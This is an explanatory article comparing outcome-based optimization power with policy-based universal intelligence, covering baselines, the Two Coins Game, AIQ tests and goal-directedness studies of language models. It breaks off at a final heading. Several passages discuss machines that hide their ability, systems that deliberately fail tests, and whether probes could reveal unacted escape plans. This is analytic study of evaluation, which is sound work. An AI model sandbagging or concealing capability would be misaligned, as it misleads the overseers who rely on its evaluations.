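# Outcome-based and policy-based measures of optimization and intelligence

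## The two kinds of measure and how each is computed

A measure of optimization or intelligence is a formula that turns facts about a system into a single number, so people can compare systems as different as a chess program, a person and natural selection. AI theorists have proposed several since the 2000s. An outcome-based measure scores the result a system actually reached on one occasion. A policy-based measure scores how well the system's way of behaving would do on average, usually over a wide range of situations.

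Outcome-based measures score what a system did, while policy-based measures score what it would do. Optimization power, which the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2008, is outcome-based and is measured in bits. Universal intelligence, which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out at length in 2007, is policy-based and gives a number between 0 and 1. The choice between the two kinds matters when luck or circumstances affect the result, because a player who guesses badly may still win.

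The formulas use a few terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history of observations a system might have. The environment receives those actions and returns observations and rewards, which are numbers for how good the current situation is. An episode is one run of a system in one environment, from a start to the moment of scoring, and the outcome is the situation at that moment. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, without specifying how much better one is than another. In chess, an episode is one game, and the outcomes are loss, draw and win, in ascending order of preference. The opponent is part of the environment. The policy is the player's complete rule for choosing moves, including moves in positions that never come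 up.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008) introduces the idea in *Optimization* with the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains very roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would give a vehicle of any kind, and most of the working vehicles that could be made from the same parts would suit a driver less well. Whoever produces a Corolla has therefore achieved one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and the measure quantifies how small that fraction is.

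The calculation has three steps. First, rank the possible outcomes by the system's preference ordering. Second, take the outcome that the system reached and add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good, including the one it reached. The baseline distribution here means the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the system did not optimize. Third, take minus the base-2 logarithm of that sum:

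optimization power of x = −log₂ [ sum of p(y) over all outcomes y at least as good as x ]

where x is the outcome that the system reached and p is the baseline distribution.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such formulas, gives an example in which a system reaches the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so their total probability is 1/4, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/4 gives a score of 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. The worst would score 0, because all eight outcomes are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached, so 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million.

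The second step can be read in two ways, which can give different answers. The first is to divide the number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved by the number of all outcomes. Yudkowsky first states the measure this way for finite cases, and it amounts to a baseline on which every outcome is equally likely. The second reading appears in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), where Yudkowsky describes the score as the improbability of the result "in the absence of optimization". On this reading, the baseline has to reflect how things would tend to go anyway. If the two best of the eight outcomes have a combined probability of 1/2 under that baseline, the second best scores only 1 bit. If their combined probability is 1/1024, it scores 10 bits.

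A reader's comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a realistic example of why the difference matters. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A bare count over all possible states of the world gives the same number in both places, but a baseline fitted to the surroundings gives a higher number in the desert. The commenter argues that choosing the right baseline is more or less the whole problem, since choosing it already involves judging which tasks are hard. The review suggests two candidates: what one would expect to happen if one did not act, or if one took some default action. These can differ, and the formula does not specify which to use.

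Another commenter worries that the score depends on the observer. Someone who fully understands a program will find nothing it does surprising, and would seemingly have to conclude that it never optimizes. The reply in the same discussion is that surprise should be measured by assuming no optimizer is present, regardless of what the observer knows. This seems right, and it prevents knowledge of the system from lowering its score, but it doesn't specify which world without an optimizer to imagine.

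Yudkowsky also argues that a result that would be very improbable without optimization is strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One of his readers added a qualification. If any optimizer in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. The bits measure how far up the ordering the result lies relative to the baseline. Calculating the probability that an optimizer was at work also requires an assumption about what optimizers usually achieve.

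The measure also depends on the choice of preference ordering. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 1 in 2^30, so someone who chooses the ordering after seeing the sequence can rank it first and claim 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to attribute preferences to a system only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the total description of events by more than the length of the statement. Attributing preferences to the coin fails this test because naming the "preferred" sequence takes as much space as reporting the flips.

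The measure uses only the order of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. The second best of three equally likely outcomes scores 0.585 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* treats this as a defect and tries to fix it with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number instead of a rank. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so a sound measure must not depend on them. One variant meets this requirement by measuring utility from the worst outcome upward, but its scores change when someone adds a terrible outcome that has no chance of happening. The review ends without recommending any version.

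Everything so far concerns a single outcome. When an action's outcome depends on chance, the same review scores the action by averaging the bits of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probability that the action leads to each one. Yudkowsky mentions other extensions of the basic measure, such as dividing the bits by the resources a system used or ranking whole plans by their expected utility.

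### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, survey dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and distil them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then derive their formula by replacing each part of that sentence with a mathematical object.

The agent is modeled as a policy, written π, which gives a probability for every action after every possible history. Anything can produce those probabilities, including an algorithm or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, likewise gives a probability for every next perception after every history. A perception consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward comes from the environment because one cannot explain to an arbitrary machine what its goal is. Legg and Hutter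 compare this with training an animal by giving it treats. The agent's goal in the narrow sense is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, so specifying an environment is enough to specify a test.

"Ability to achieve" becomes the value V(π, μ), the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. A plain total is a problem because it can grow without limit and because which agent scores higher may depend on when one stops counting. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer leads by about 936 to 900.

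The usual remedy is to discount rewards, shrinking each one by a constant factor for every cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, an agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. But any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter therefore drop the discount and instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Every value then lies between 0 and 1, and each environment's own rewards determine how much an early success is worth compared with a late one.

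The value is an expectation, an average over all possible chance outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Legg and Hutter chose an expectation because, in their view, an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, and such an agent can still fail. Their measure therefore differs from any that scores the result of a single episode.

The measure's "wide range of environments" includes every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate. These environments can involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign a probability of one half to each side of a fair coin, even though no program can predict a particular series of tosses. A wider class would include environments that have no finite description. Nobody could test an agent in those environments, and they would mostly have no pattern to learn.

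There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, a good candidate answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, but then gives 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses should do well on average, and this happens only if the average gives simple environments more weight.

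To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long string of random digits has high complexity, because hardly any program can do better than contain the string itself. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion. Putting the parts together gives

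Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments with bounded total reward. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the policy's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor concerns hypotheses about how the world works, not how hard it is to do well there. An environment with an intricate pattern of observations is complex if only a long program can describe it, but it is as easy as possible if it pays the full reward whatever the agent does.

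The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so the definition has to specify a reference machine. Switching to another universal computer changes every complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. That constant can be large enough to change how the agents rank.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly different version that reintroduces discounting and allows a somewhat larger class of environments. In this version no policy scores exactly 0 or exactly 1, because one computable environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, whatever the policy does. The 0-to-1 scale for rewards is mostly a convenience. As Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, shifting or rescaling any bounded rewards to fit it does not change which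 policies are best in an ordinary environment.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. To be sure that a 500-bit program is the shortest that produces a given output, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and call Υ a definition of intelligence rather than a test. They compare it with the mathematical definition of randomness, which is also uncomputable and which statisticians approximate with sets of tests. For a practical test of intelligence, they suggest generating random programs, treating each as an environment, and weighting an agent's results by program length. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), a shorter survey by the same pair, names a possible substitute for K: Levin's Kt complexity, which takes into account a program's running time as well as its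 length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness also hold that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and they propose an approximation.

A policy that achieves the highest possible Υ can still be described precisely. It is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). After each perception, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule and then picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the updated mixture. Leike and Hutter write a policy's Υ as its value in a single environment that mixes all the others, which is like drawing an environment with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and running the policy in it. AIXI maximizes this value by definition, so no policy scores higher on Υ, provided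 that AIXI and Υ use the same reference machine. The two agree because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed around AIXI.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, still treats AIXI as the upper bound on machine intelligence. In the report, this means that no agent can beat AIXI's average reward across environments, although a specialist can earn more than AIXI in the environments it specializes in.

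AIXI, like Υ, is uncomputable. For some uncomputable quantities, there is still a procedure that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, proves that no such procedure exists for AIXI's choices, though one does exist for the choices of an agent whose expected reward falls short of the maximum by no more than a chosen margin. Leike and Hutter show that, with discounted rewards, a policy can score as close to AIXI as one likes by storing AIXI's actions for enough initial steps in a lookup table and acting arbitrarily afterwards. Such a table exists for every length, but no algorithm can fill them all in.

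### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game simple enough to score by both methods. Two 50-cent coins go up in the air, and before they land the player guesses how many will show heads: none, one or two. A correct guess wins both coins, which is a reward of 1. A wrong guess earns 0. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads a quarter of the time each. In the original the game repeats without end, which would let the total reward pass 1, so take a single round. (Repeated rounds give the same values if the prize is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.)

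In the policy-based calculation, a player who always guesses "one head" has an expected reward of 0.5, and a player who always guesses "no heads" has an expected reward of 0.25. Neither value depends on the result of any throw, so both can be calculated beforehand.

Optimization power is measured against a baseline, which here is a player who guesses at random. This player wins a third of the time, because one of the three guesses is right however the coins land. There are two outcomes, and winning ranks above losing. The baseline probability of doing at least as well as a win is 1/3, so any win scores log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The probability of doing at least as well as a loss is 1, so any loss scores 0. The score depends only on the outcome, so if both coins land tails, a player who guessed "no heads" gets 1.585 bits and a player who made the better guess of "one head" gets 0.

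The average score over many rounds does depend on the player's policy. A player who always says "one head" wins half the time and averages 0.79 bits, while one who always says "no heads" averages 0.40 bits.

| Policy | Chance of winning | Value | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "one head" | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Guess at random | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Always guess "no heads" | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

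The random guesser in the middle row is the baseline, which supposedly does not optimize, yet its average in the last column is 0.53 bits. A loss scores zero and a win always scores above zero, so luck can only raise the average. Averages should therefore be compared with the random guesser's average rather than with zero. For example, the player who always says "no heads" has a positive average but does worse than chance.

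The score in bits also depends on the baseline, although the values of 0.5 and 0.25 do not. If the default is to say "no heads", a win has a baseline probability of 1/4 and scores 2 bits. If the default is to say "one head", or if one counts winning and losing as two equal outcomes, a win scores 1 bit.

In this game the average bits rank the three policies in the same order as their values, but only because there are just two outcomes. Averaging does not generally turn an outcome-based score into a policy-based one. Take a game with three outcomes, equally likely at baseline, that pay 0, 0.9 and 1. They score 0, 0.585 and 1.585 bits. A player who always gets 0.9 has a value of 0.9 and averages 0.585 bits. A player who gets 1 in 60% of games and 0 in the rest has a value of only 0.6 but averages 0.95 bits. The second player averages more bits because the score uses only the order of the payoffs,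 which doesn't show that 0.9 is nearly as good as 1.

The table gives each policy's value in the fair-coin game, which is only one of the infinitely many environments that universal intelligence, Υ, sums over. That value enters the sum multiplied by a small weight. Other terms come from versions of the game with biased coins. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time and exactly one head only 18%, so the fixed guess that was best with fair coins becomes a poor one. Legg and Hutter mention a player who counts the heads over repeated rounds and changes the guess when the coins look biased. Counting gains this player nothing in the fair game but raises the sum, because a policy that adapts collects reward from many more versions of the game than a fixed guess does.

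### What each calculation needs

Optimization power is computed from a preference ordering, a baseline distribution and a result. One episode is enough, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how the system chose its actions, or even whether a policy produced the result. But someone has to supply the ordering and the baseline, and the Two Coins Game shows how much the measured value depends on the baseline.

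Universal intelligence is computed from a full policy and a weighting of environments. It needs no baseline, and it needs no separate ordering because the rewards are part of each environment. But a policy covers every history that could arise, and no finite record of behaviour contains all of that. An observer who has chosen a baseline and watches a single round of the game can calculate the player's optimization power exactly, but has seen only one guess from the player's policy.

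## A capable system that is trapped or does not try

In a 2008 comment on *Optimization*, a reader described to Yudkowsky two identical computers locked underground on the Moon. Both run software that would make them very powerful optimizers on the surface, but only one has enough chemical energy and heat around it to start up fusion power or get out some other way. The reader asked whether the two are equally powerful.

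The two computers get different scores in bits. Suppose the only outcomes we distinguish are "still buried" and "out", both computers prefer "out", and a machine that did not optimize would have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting out. The computer with energy gets out and scores about 30 bits, while the one without energy stays buried and scores 0. The first score depends on the baseline, but the worst outcome scores 0 under any baseline, so choosing a baseline to suit the second computer's poor surroundings can't raise its score.

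Both computers have the same universal intelligence, Υ. Identical machines with identical software respond to any history in the same way, so they have the same policy, which is the only thing about them that affects Υ. They behave differently on the Moon only because they observe different things there. Being buried with energy and being buried without it are at most two environments in an infinite sum, and each computer's Υ includes how well it would do in both.

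### Where the system ends

The reader was mainly worried about where to draw the boundary of an optimization process. If the process includes the energy reserves, the computers themselves can still be called equally powerful, but then it is unclear how much of the universe must be included before a process has one definite power. An earlier comment in the thread raised a similar problem. Its writer might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island could make at best a litter or maybe a wooden bicycle.

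Yudkowsky replied to the desert island comment that this is one reason to speak of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers. Building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science as well as a crew of engineers. On this view, the 30 bits belong to everything that produced the result, including the energy, and the two Moon computers are parts of two different processes. Each process then has a definite score, but that score no longer describes the computer. Another commenter accepted this and would simply judge optimization by its results.

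Υ, too, depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. A policy specifies an action for every history, so its definition does not allow for running out of power. If the energy supply belongs to the environment, the two computers have the same policy. If it belongs to the agent, the second computer's policy is to compute until the power fails and then do nothing, which is worse in most environments. The claim that the computers have equal Υ therefore assumes that the agent is only the hardware and software, and that the energy supply is part of the environment.

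A commenter called Nominull objected that defining intelligence as the ability to shape the world is odd, because amputating a man's limbs would then immediately make him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing optimization power, which is the ability to shape the world, from intelligence, which is how efficiently someone uses their resources. He said the man would lose some power, but if he could still shape the world as he wished without limbs, he must be very intelligent.

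This works for the man, who can presumably still talk and so still achieve something, but it doesn't help with the second Moon computer, because zero bits divided by any amount of resources is still zero. Υ handles both cases the same way, provided the boundary runs between the brain and the limbs. The brain still sends the same motor commands after the same history, and the amputation changes only what those commands achieve.

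Yudkowsky also uses the word "ability" in his reply, which fits the formula badly. A person has an ability even while asleep, whereas the formula takes only the outcome reached. Elsewhere in the thread, he says that whether to call something an optimization process at all depends on whether it reaches the same goal on multiple occasions and from different starting points. This requirement sounds more like a policy-based measure, but it is a condition for applying the formula, not a term in it. Once it is met, the formula still calculates the bits from a single result.

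### Computing without achieving anything

A computer can also fail because its own method is too slow. The AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed this case in the comments under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). A critic had argued that Yudkowsky's measure ignores time and memory, and so would rank exhaustive search highest, even though it is a "brain-dead" algorithm that tries every possibility in turn. Armstrong replied that the measure already includes these costs because it starts from the outcome achieved. An AI scores zero if it spends all its time calculating and never achieves anything, or if it has too little memory to finish. If somebody is going to smash the AI unless it produces something within a year, exhaustive search will not produce anything in time.

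The critic then objected that exhaustive search would score differently after ten minutes than after ten years, which seems to leave the measure undefined. Armstrong answered that the score applies to a particular system, meaning the agent together with its code, hardware and available power. The definition fails only for an algorithm in the abstract. This also settles the Moon case in the same way as Yudkowsky's reply about processes, because the two computers have different amounts of power available and are therefore different systems.

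Armstrong seems right about bits, but an AI that achieves nothing scores exactly zero only if the world it leaves alone ranks at the bottom, or if the baseline was certain to produce a result at least as good. Otherwise it can score a few bits by luck, like the random guesser in the Two Coins Game.

The critic's complaint applies better to Υ. In Legg and Hutter's framework the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent computes its next action. An agent that searches for a billion years before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly, as long as each search ends.

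### Idle here or idle everywhere

The systems discussed so far would act if they could. Before giving their definition, Legg and Hutter briefly consider agents that are able to act but don't. They write that an agent could perhaps be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, or without any desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment. Its intelligence would then be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". They are interested in a concrete kind of intelligence, which appears only when an agent actively pursues a goal.

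Υ does not detect such hidden ability, even though it scores what a system would do as well as what it did. The definition ignores an agent's internal workings, so it neither limits them nor gives credit for them. A machine might prove theorems and plan escapes all day but send out the same null action after every history. It would have the same do-nothing policy as an empty box wired to send the null action, so the two would have the same Υ.

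The buried computer could therefore stay buried for any of three reasons, and a single episode on the Moon would look much the same in each case.

| Why the computer stays buried | Bits on the Moon | Υ |
|---|---|---|
| It has no energy to act with | 0 | Unaffected |
| It has energy, but declines to act in this environment | 0 | Slightly lower |
| It declines to act in every environment | 0 | That of the do-nothing policy |

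"Slightly" in the middle row can be made precise. No value exceeds 1, so scoring zero in a single environment lowers Υ by at most that environment's weight. If the Moon takes 30 bits to specify, that is at most about one billionth. The actual loss would be somewhat larger because a policy responds to histories. A computer that does nothing whenever its history looks like the Moon also does nothing in every other environment that looks the same up to that point. Even so, a computer that is idle on the Moon and performs very well elsewhere keeps nearly all of its Υ.

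Υ therefore credits a system with ability that it leaves unused in one environment, provided that it uses the ability in another. An observer could discover the ability by putting the computer in that other environment, just as supplying energy would reveal the ability of a computer that only lacked energy. No such experiment would reveal the ability of a computer that is idle in every environment.

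Legg and Hutter's remark about practical consequence is true of a system that stays idle after every history, but nobody observes every history. A machine that has stayed idle in a thousand environments may still act in the next one, and that could matter a great deal.

### Estimating Υ from episodes

Any practical test of Υ has to work from a finite sample of environments, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. Legg and Veness built one, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) test, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The test uses random programs as environments, as Legg and Hutter had suggested, and generates each one by drawing random bits until the program is complete. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being drawn, so short programs dominate the sample without explicit weights, and nobody has to find the shortest program for each environment.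 The agent plays one episode in each environment, and its AIQ is the average reward it earns.

The test estimates a policy-based score from outcomes. It replaces the expected reward in each environment with the reward the agent earned in a single trial, and uses a large sample to average out luck.

The environments are programs in an extended version of BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. In each cycle, the program receives the agent's latest actions and returns an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The test discards any program that needs more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs stay within this limit.

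The first bit of each program decides whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. Any agent whose actions ignore the rewards therefore averages zero, including one that acts at random or never acts. A machine that hides its ability everywhere has the same AIQ as a machine with no ability.

Legg and Veness compared six agents. Random picks actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward that followed each action and usually chooses the action with the highest average, ignoring its observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a predictive model of its environment and simulating possible futures. All of them except the much slower MC-AIXI ran on 10,000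 sampled programs per test.

With episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. Random scored zero, followed in ascending order by Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower because they had less time to learn. The order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI was no longer first, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn. More simulations per decision consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, while modelling longer stretches of history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

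*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiment. The simpler agents' scores matched the originals well, but MC-AIXI's differed. An earlier talk on the same work, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016), gives the numbers. At 100,000 cycles, Freq and the three Q-learning agents scored about 1 point below the originals, and MC-AIXI scored 4.3 points below, with a margin of 1.8 either way. At 1,000 cycles, MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points above the original. The original settings for MC-AIXI were unknown, which may explain the differences. The ranking by best score did not change.

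The settings matter more than these small differences suggest. Vadinský ran MC-AIXI in 840 configurations, which had an average AIQ of 47.5 at 100,000 cycles. One group of 16 configurations averaged 26.8, and the best group, of 192, averaged 51.9. The planning horizon made the largest difference. Configurations that planned one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. An AIQ score for MC-AIXI therefore applies to one configuration, much as Armstrong's bits apply to one system.

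Legg and Veness found that small changes to the reference machine made no qualitative difference. Vadinský confirmed this for the size of the observations but not for the number of available actions. Raising that number from 5 to as many as 20 lowered most agents' scores, especially MC-AIXI's, and changed the ranking. The agents' settings may have been tuned too closely to five actions. Vadinský concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings.

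Episode length still matters with newer agents. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) compared two neural-network agents, VPG and PPO, with Q-learning. The best scores were comparable after enough training but differed widely after little training. A capable learner can therefore score poorly on a short test even when it is trying to do well.

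### Comparing performance with ability

The AIQ test cannot tell whether a low score comes from an agent that is unable to do better or from one that does not use what it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

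goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

where each term is an expected return, the total reward on a task. "Actual" is the model's own return and "random" is that of a policy choosing actions uniformly at random. "Full use" is the highest return available to any policy with the model's level of the relevant skills. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its skills allow, even if it did the task badly. A score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

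The tasks involve stacking up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It isn't told their heights, but it can measure any block any number of times. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so repeated measurements give a better estimate. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower in which the model made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of those simulated towers is the "full use" return.

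To see how the formula works, take four blocks. Two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. If a model's measuring skill should allow 16.8 cm and its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67. (The last two heights are invented for the illustration.)

In the second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide all the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions changed at random and a fifth of the replies it received contained a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of these with measuring the heights. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, running each 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks.

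Most of the models did not fully use their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They appeared to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

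The goal-directedness scores compared each model's performance with its skill. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it because they built towers about as well there as when building was the whole task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the others on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

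When the Gemini models were led through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, they generally did better than on the undivided task, so confusion from the longer conversation explains at most part of the shortfall. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its estimated ability.

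This comes closer than Υ or bits to measuring whether a system tries, but it still infers ability from behaviour. Everitt and colleagues state that this requires assuming that small subtasks demand less goal-directedness than the whole task. A model that also holds back on the subtasks will look less skilled and more goal-directed than it is. If it acts at random on everything, full use of its apparent skills is no better than chance, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The same happens with the Moon computer without energy, because every policy leads to the same outcome. The measure also covers only pursuit of the stated goal. A model trained to keep its answers short may be pursuing that goal instead when it stops measuring.

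Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, build on this work and argue that behaviour alone is not enough to judge goal-directedness. A system that consistently fails may lack the skill rather than the goal, and a system with different goals may behave as its testers want, or deliberately fail a test, when that serves those goals. The researchers therefore examined both the behaviour and the internal representations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which had to move one step at a time to a goal square in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares with varying numbers of walls.

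The study also tested the model's behaviour. The model chose the best move less often in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. This behaviour would hardly affect a measure based only on reaching the goal, since the model still succeeded 98.9% of the time.

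To examine the model's internal state, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small programs that estimate particular facts from the numbers a network computes while it runs. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with what the probes recovered. After the model reasoned in writing, its internal state held less of the map and the longer plans, and more about the next move.

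In principle, probes of this kind could distinguish the machine that plans escapes and never acts from the empty box with the same policy. But GPT-OSS-20B had instructions to reach the goal and mostly did, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would find a plan that a system had but did not act on.

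## A policy that always does nothing

The do-nothing policy takes the same null action whatever it observes, yet neither optimization power nor universal intelligence, Υ, reliably gives it a score of zero. Good outcomes often occur without anyone's help, and they can raise both scores even when the policy did nothing to cause them.

### Counting outcomes or using the default

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, and the one a system most prefers will happen even if the system does nothing. If the baseline distribution gives every outcome equal probability, the preferred outcome has a probability of 1/8, and the idle system scores 3 bits. If the baseline is what happens by default, that outcome has a probability of 1, and the idle system scores 0 bits.

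Counting outcomes can produce scores much higher than 3 bits. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines a list of outcomes that starts with "the laws of physics continue unbroken", followed by a huge number of ways of breaking them. Anything that ranks the first outcome highest then looks like a very strong optimizer. With 1,023 ways of breaking the laws, a stone with this preference would score 10 bits, and a longer list would raise its score. The commenter concludes that a measure has to account for what would have happened anyway, which is clearly right for idle systems.

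The default could be a world without the system or a world where the system is present but doesn't act. These can differ even for a system that never acts. A scarecrow does nothing, but if the farmer removes it, birds may eat the crop. Suppose the crop always survives with the scarecrow and survives one year in eight without it. A surviving crop then scores 3 bits if the default is a field without the scarecrow, and 0 bits if the default is a field with it. For inaction to score zero, the default has to keep the system in place and remove only its actions.

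### Luck raises the average

Even that baseline doesn't give an idle system an average of zero unless the default outcome is certain. As with the random guesser in the Two Coins Game, luck can only add to the score. Suppose all eight outcomes are equally likely by default, so that the idle system gets each of them one time in eight. From best to worst they score 3, 2, 1.42, 1, 0.68, 0.42, 0.19 and 0 bits. The average is

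3 − log₂(8!) / 8 ≈ 1.09 bits

where 8! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8, or 40,320.

The average rises with the number of outcomes, from 0.5 bits for two equally likely outcomes to 1.40 bits for a hundred. For a continuous range of outcomes, such as temperatures or profits, the default probability of doing at least as well as the idle system is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of minus its base-2 logarithm is then 1/ln 2, or 1.44 bits. No default distribution gives an idle system a higher average. How close the average comes to 1.44 depends on how the default probabilities are spread over the ranking, not on the system.

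In some cases the average score is close to zero. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one participant describes a robot that tidies a room. Without the robot's work, the room has a 1/2,048 chance of being tidy, so a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. A robot that never moves scores 11 bits in one trial out of 2,048 and nothing in the rest. Its average is about 0.005 bits.

Another participant defends Yudkowsky's measure by comparing it to length, which is zero when there is no object. But most outcomes have an optimization power above zero even when there is no optimizer.

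Subtracting the default's average, as in the comparison with the random guesser, fixes this. With eight equally likely outcomes, an idle system then averages 0 bits, a system that always reaches the best outcome averages 1.91 bits, and one that always reaches the worst averages −1.09 bits.

A commenter in the same discussion proposes instead subtracting the average score that the system's results would get if the system's own distribution of results were the baseline. An idle system still gets 0, because its distribution is the default. But a system that always brings about the worst outcome also gets 0, and one that brings about the worst outcome half the time and the second worst the other half gets −0.40 bits, although it does slightly better. So a formula can give idleness a score of 0 and still rank harmful systems in the wrong order. Some later proposals begin by requiring a score of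 0 whenever a system leaves expected utility unchanged.

### When doing nothing is the right choice

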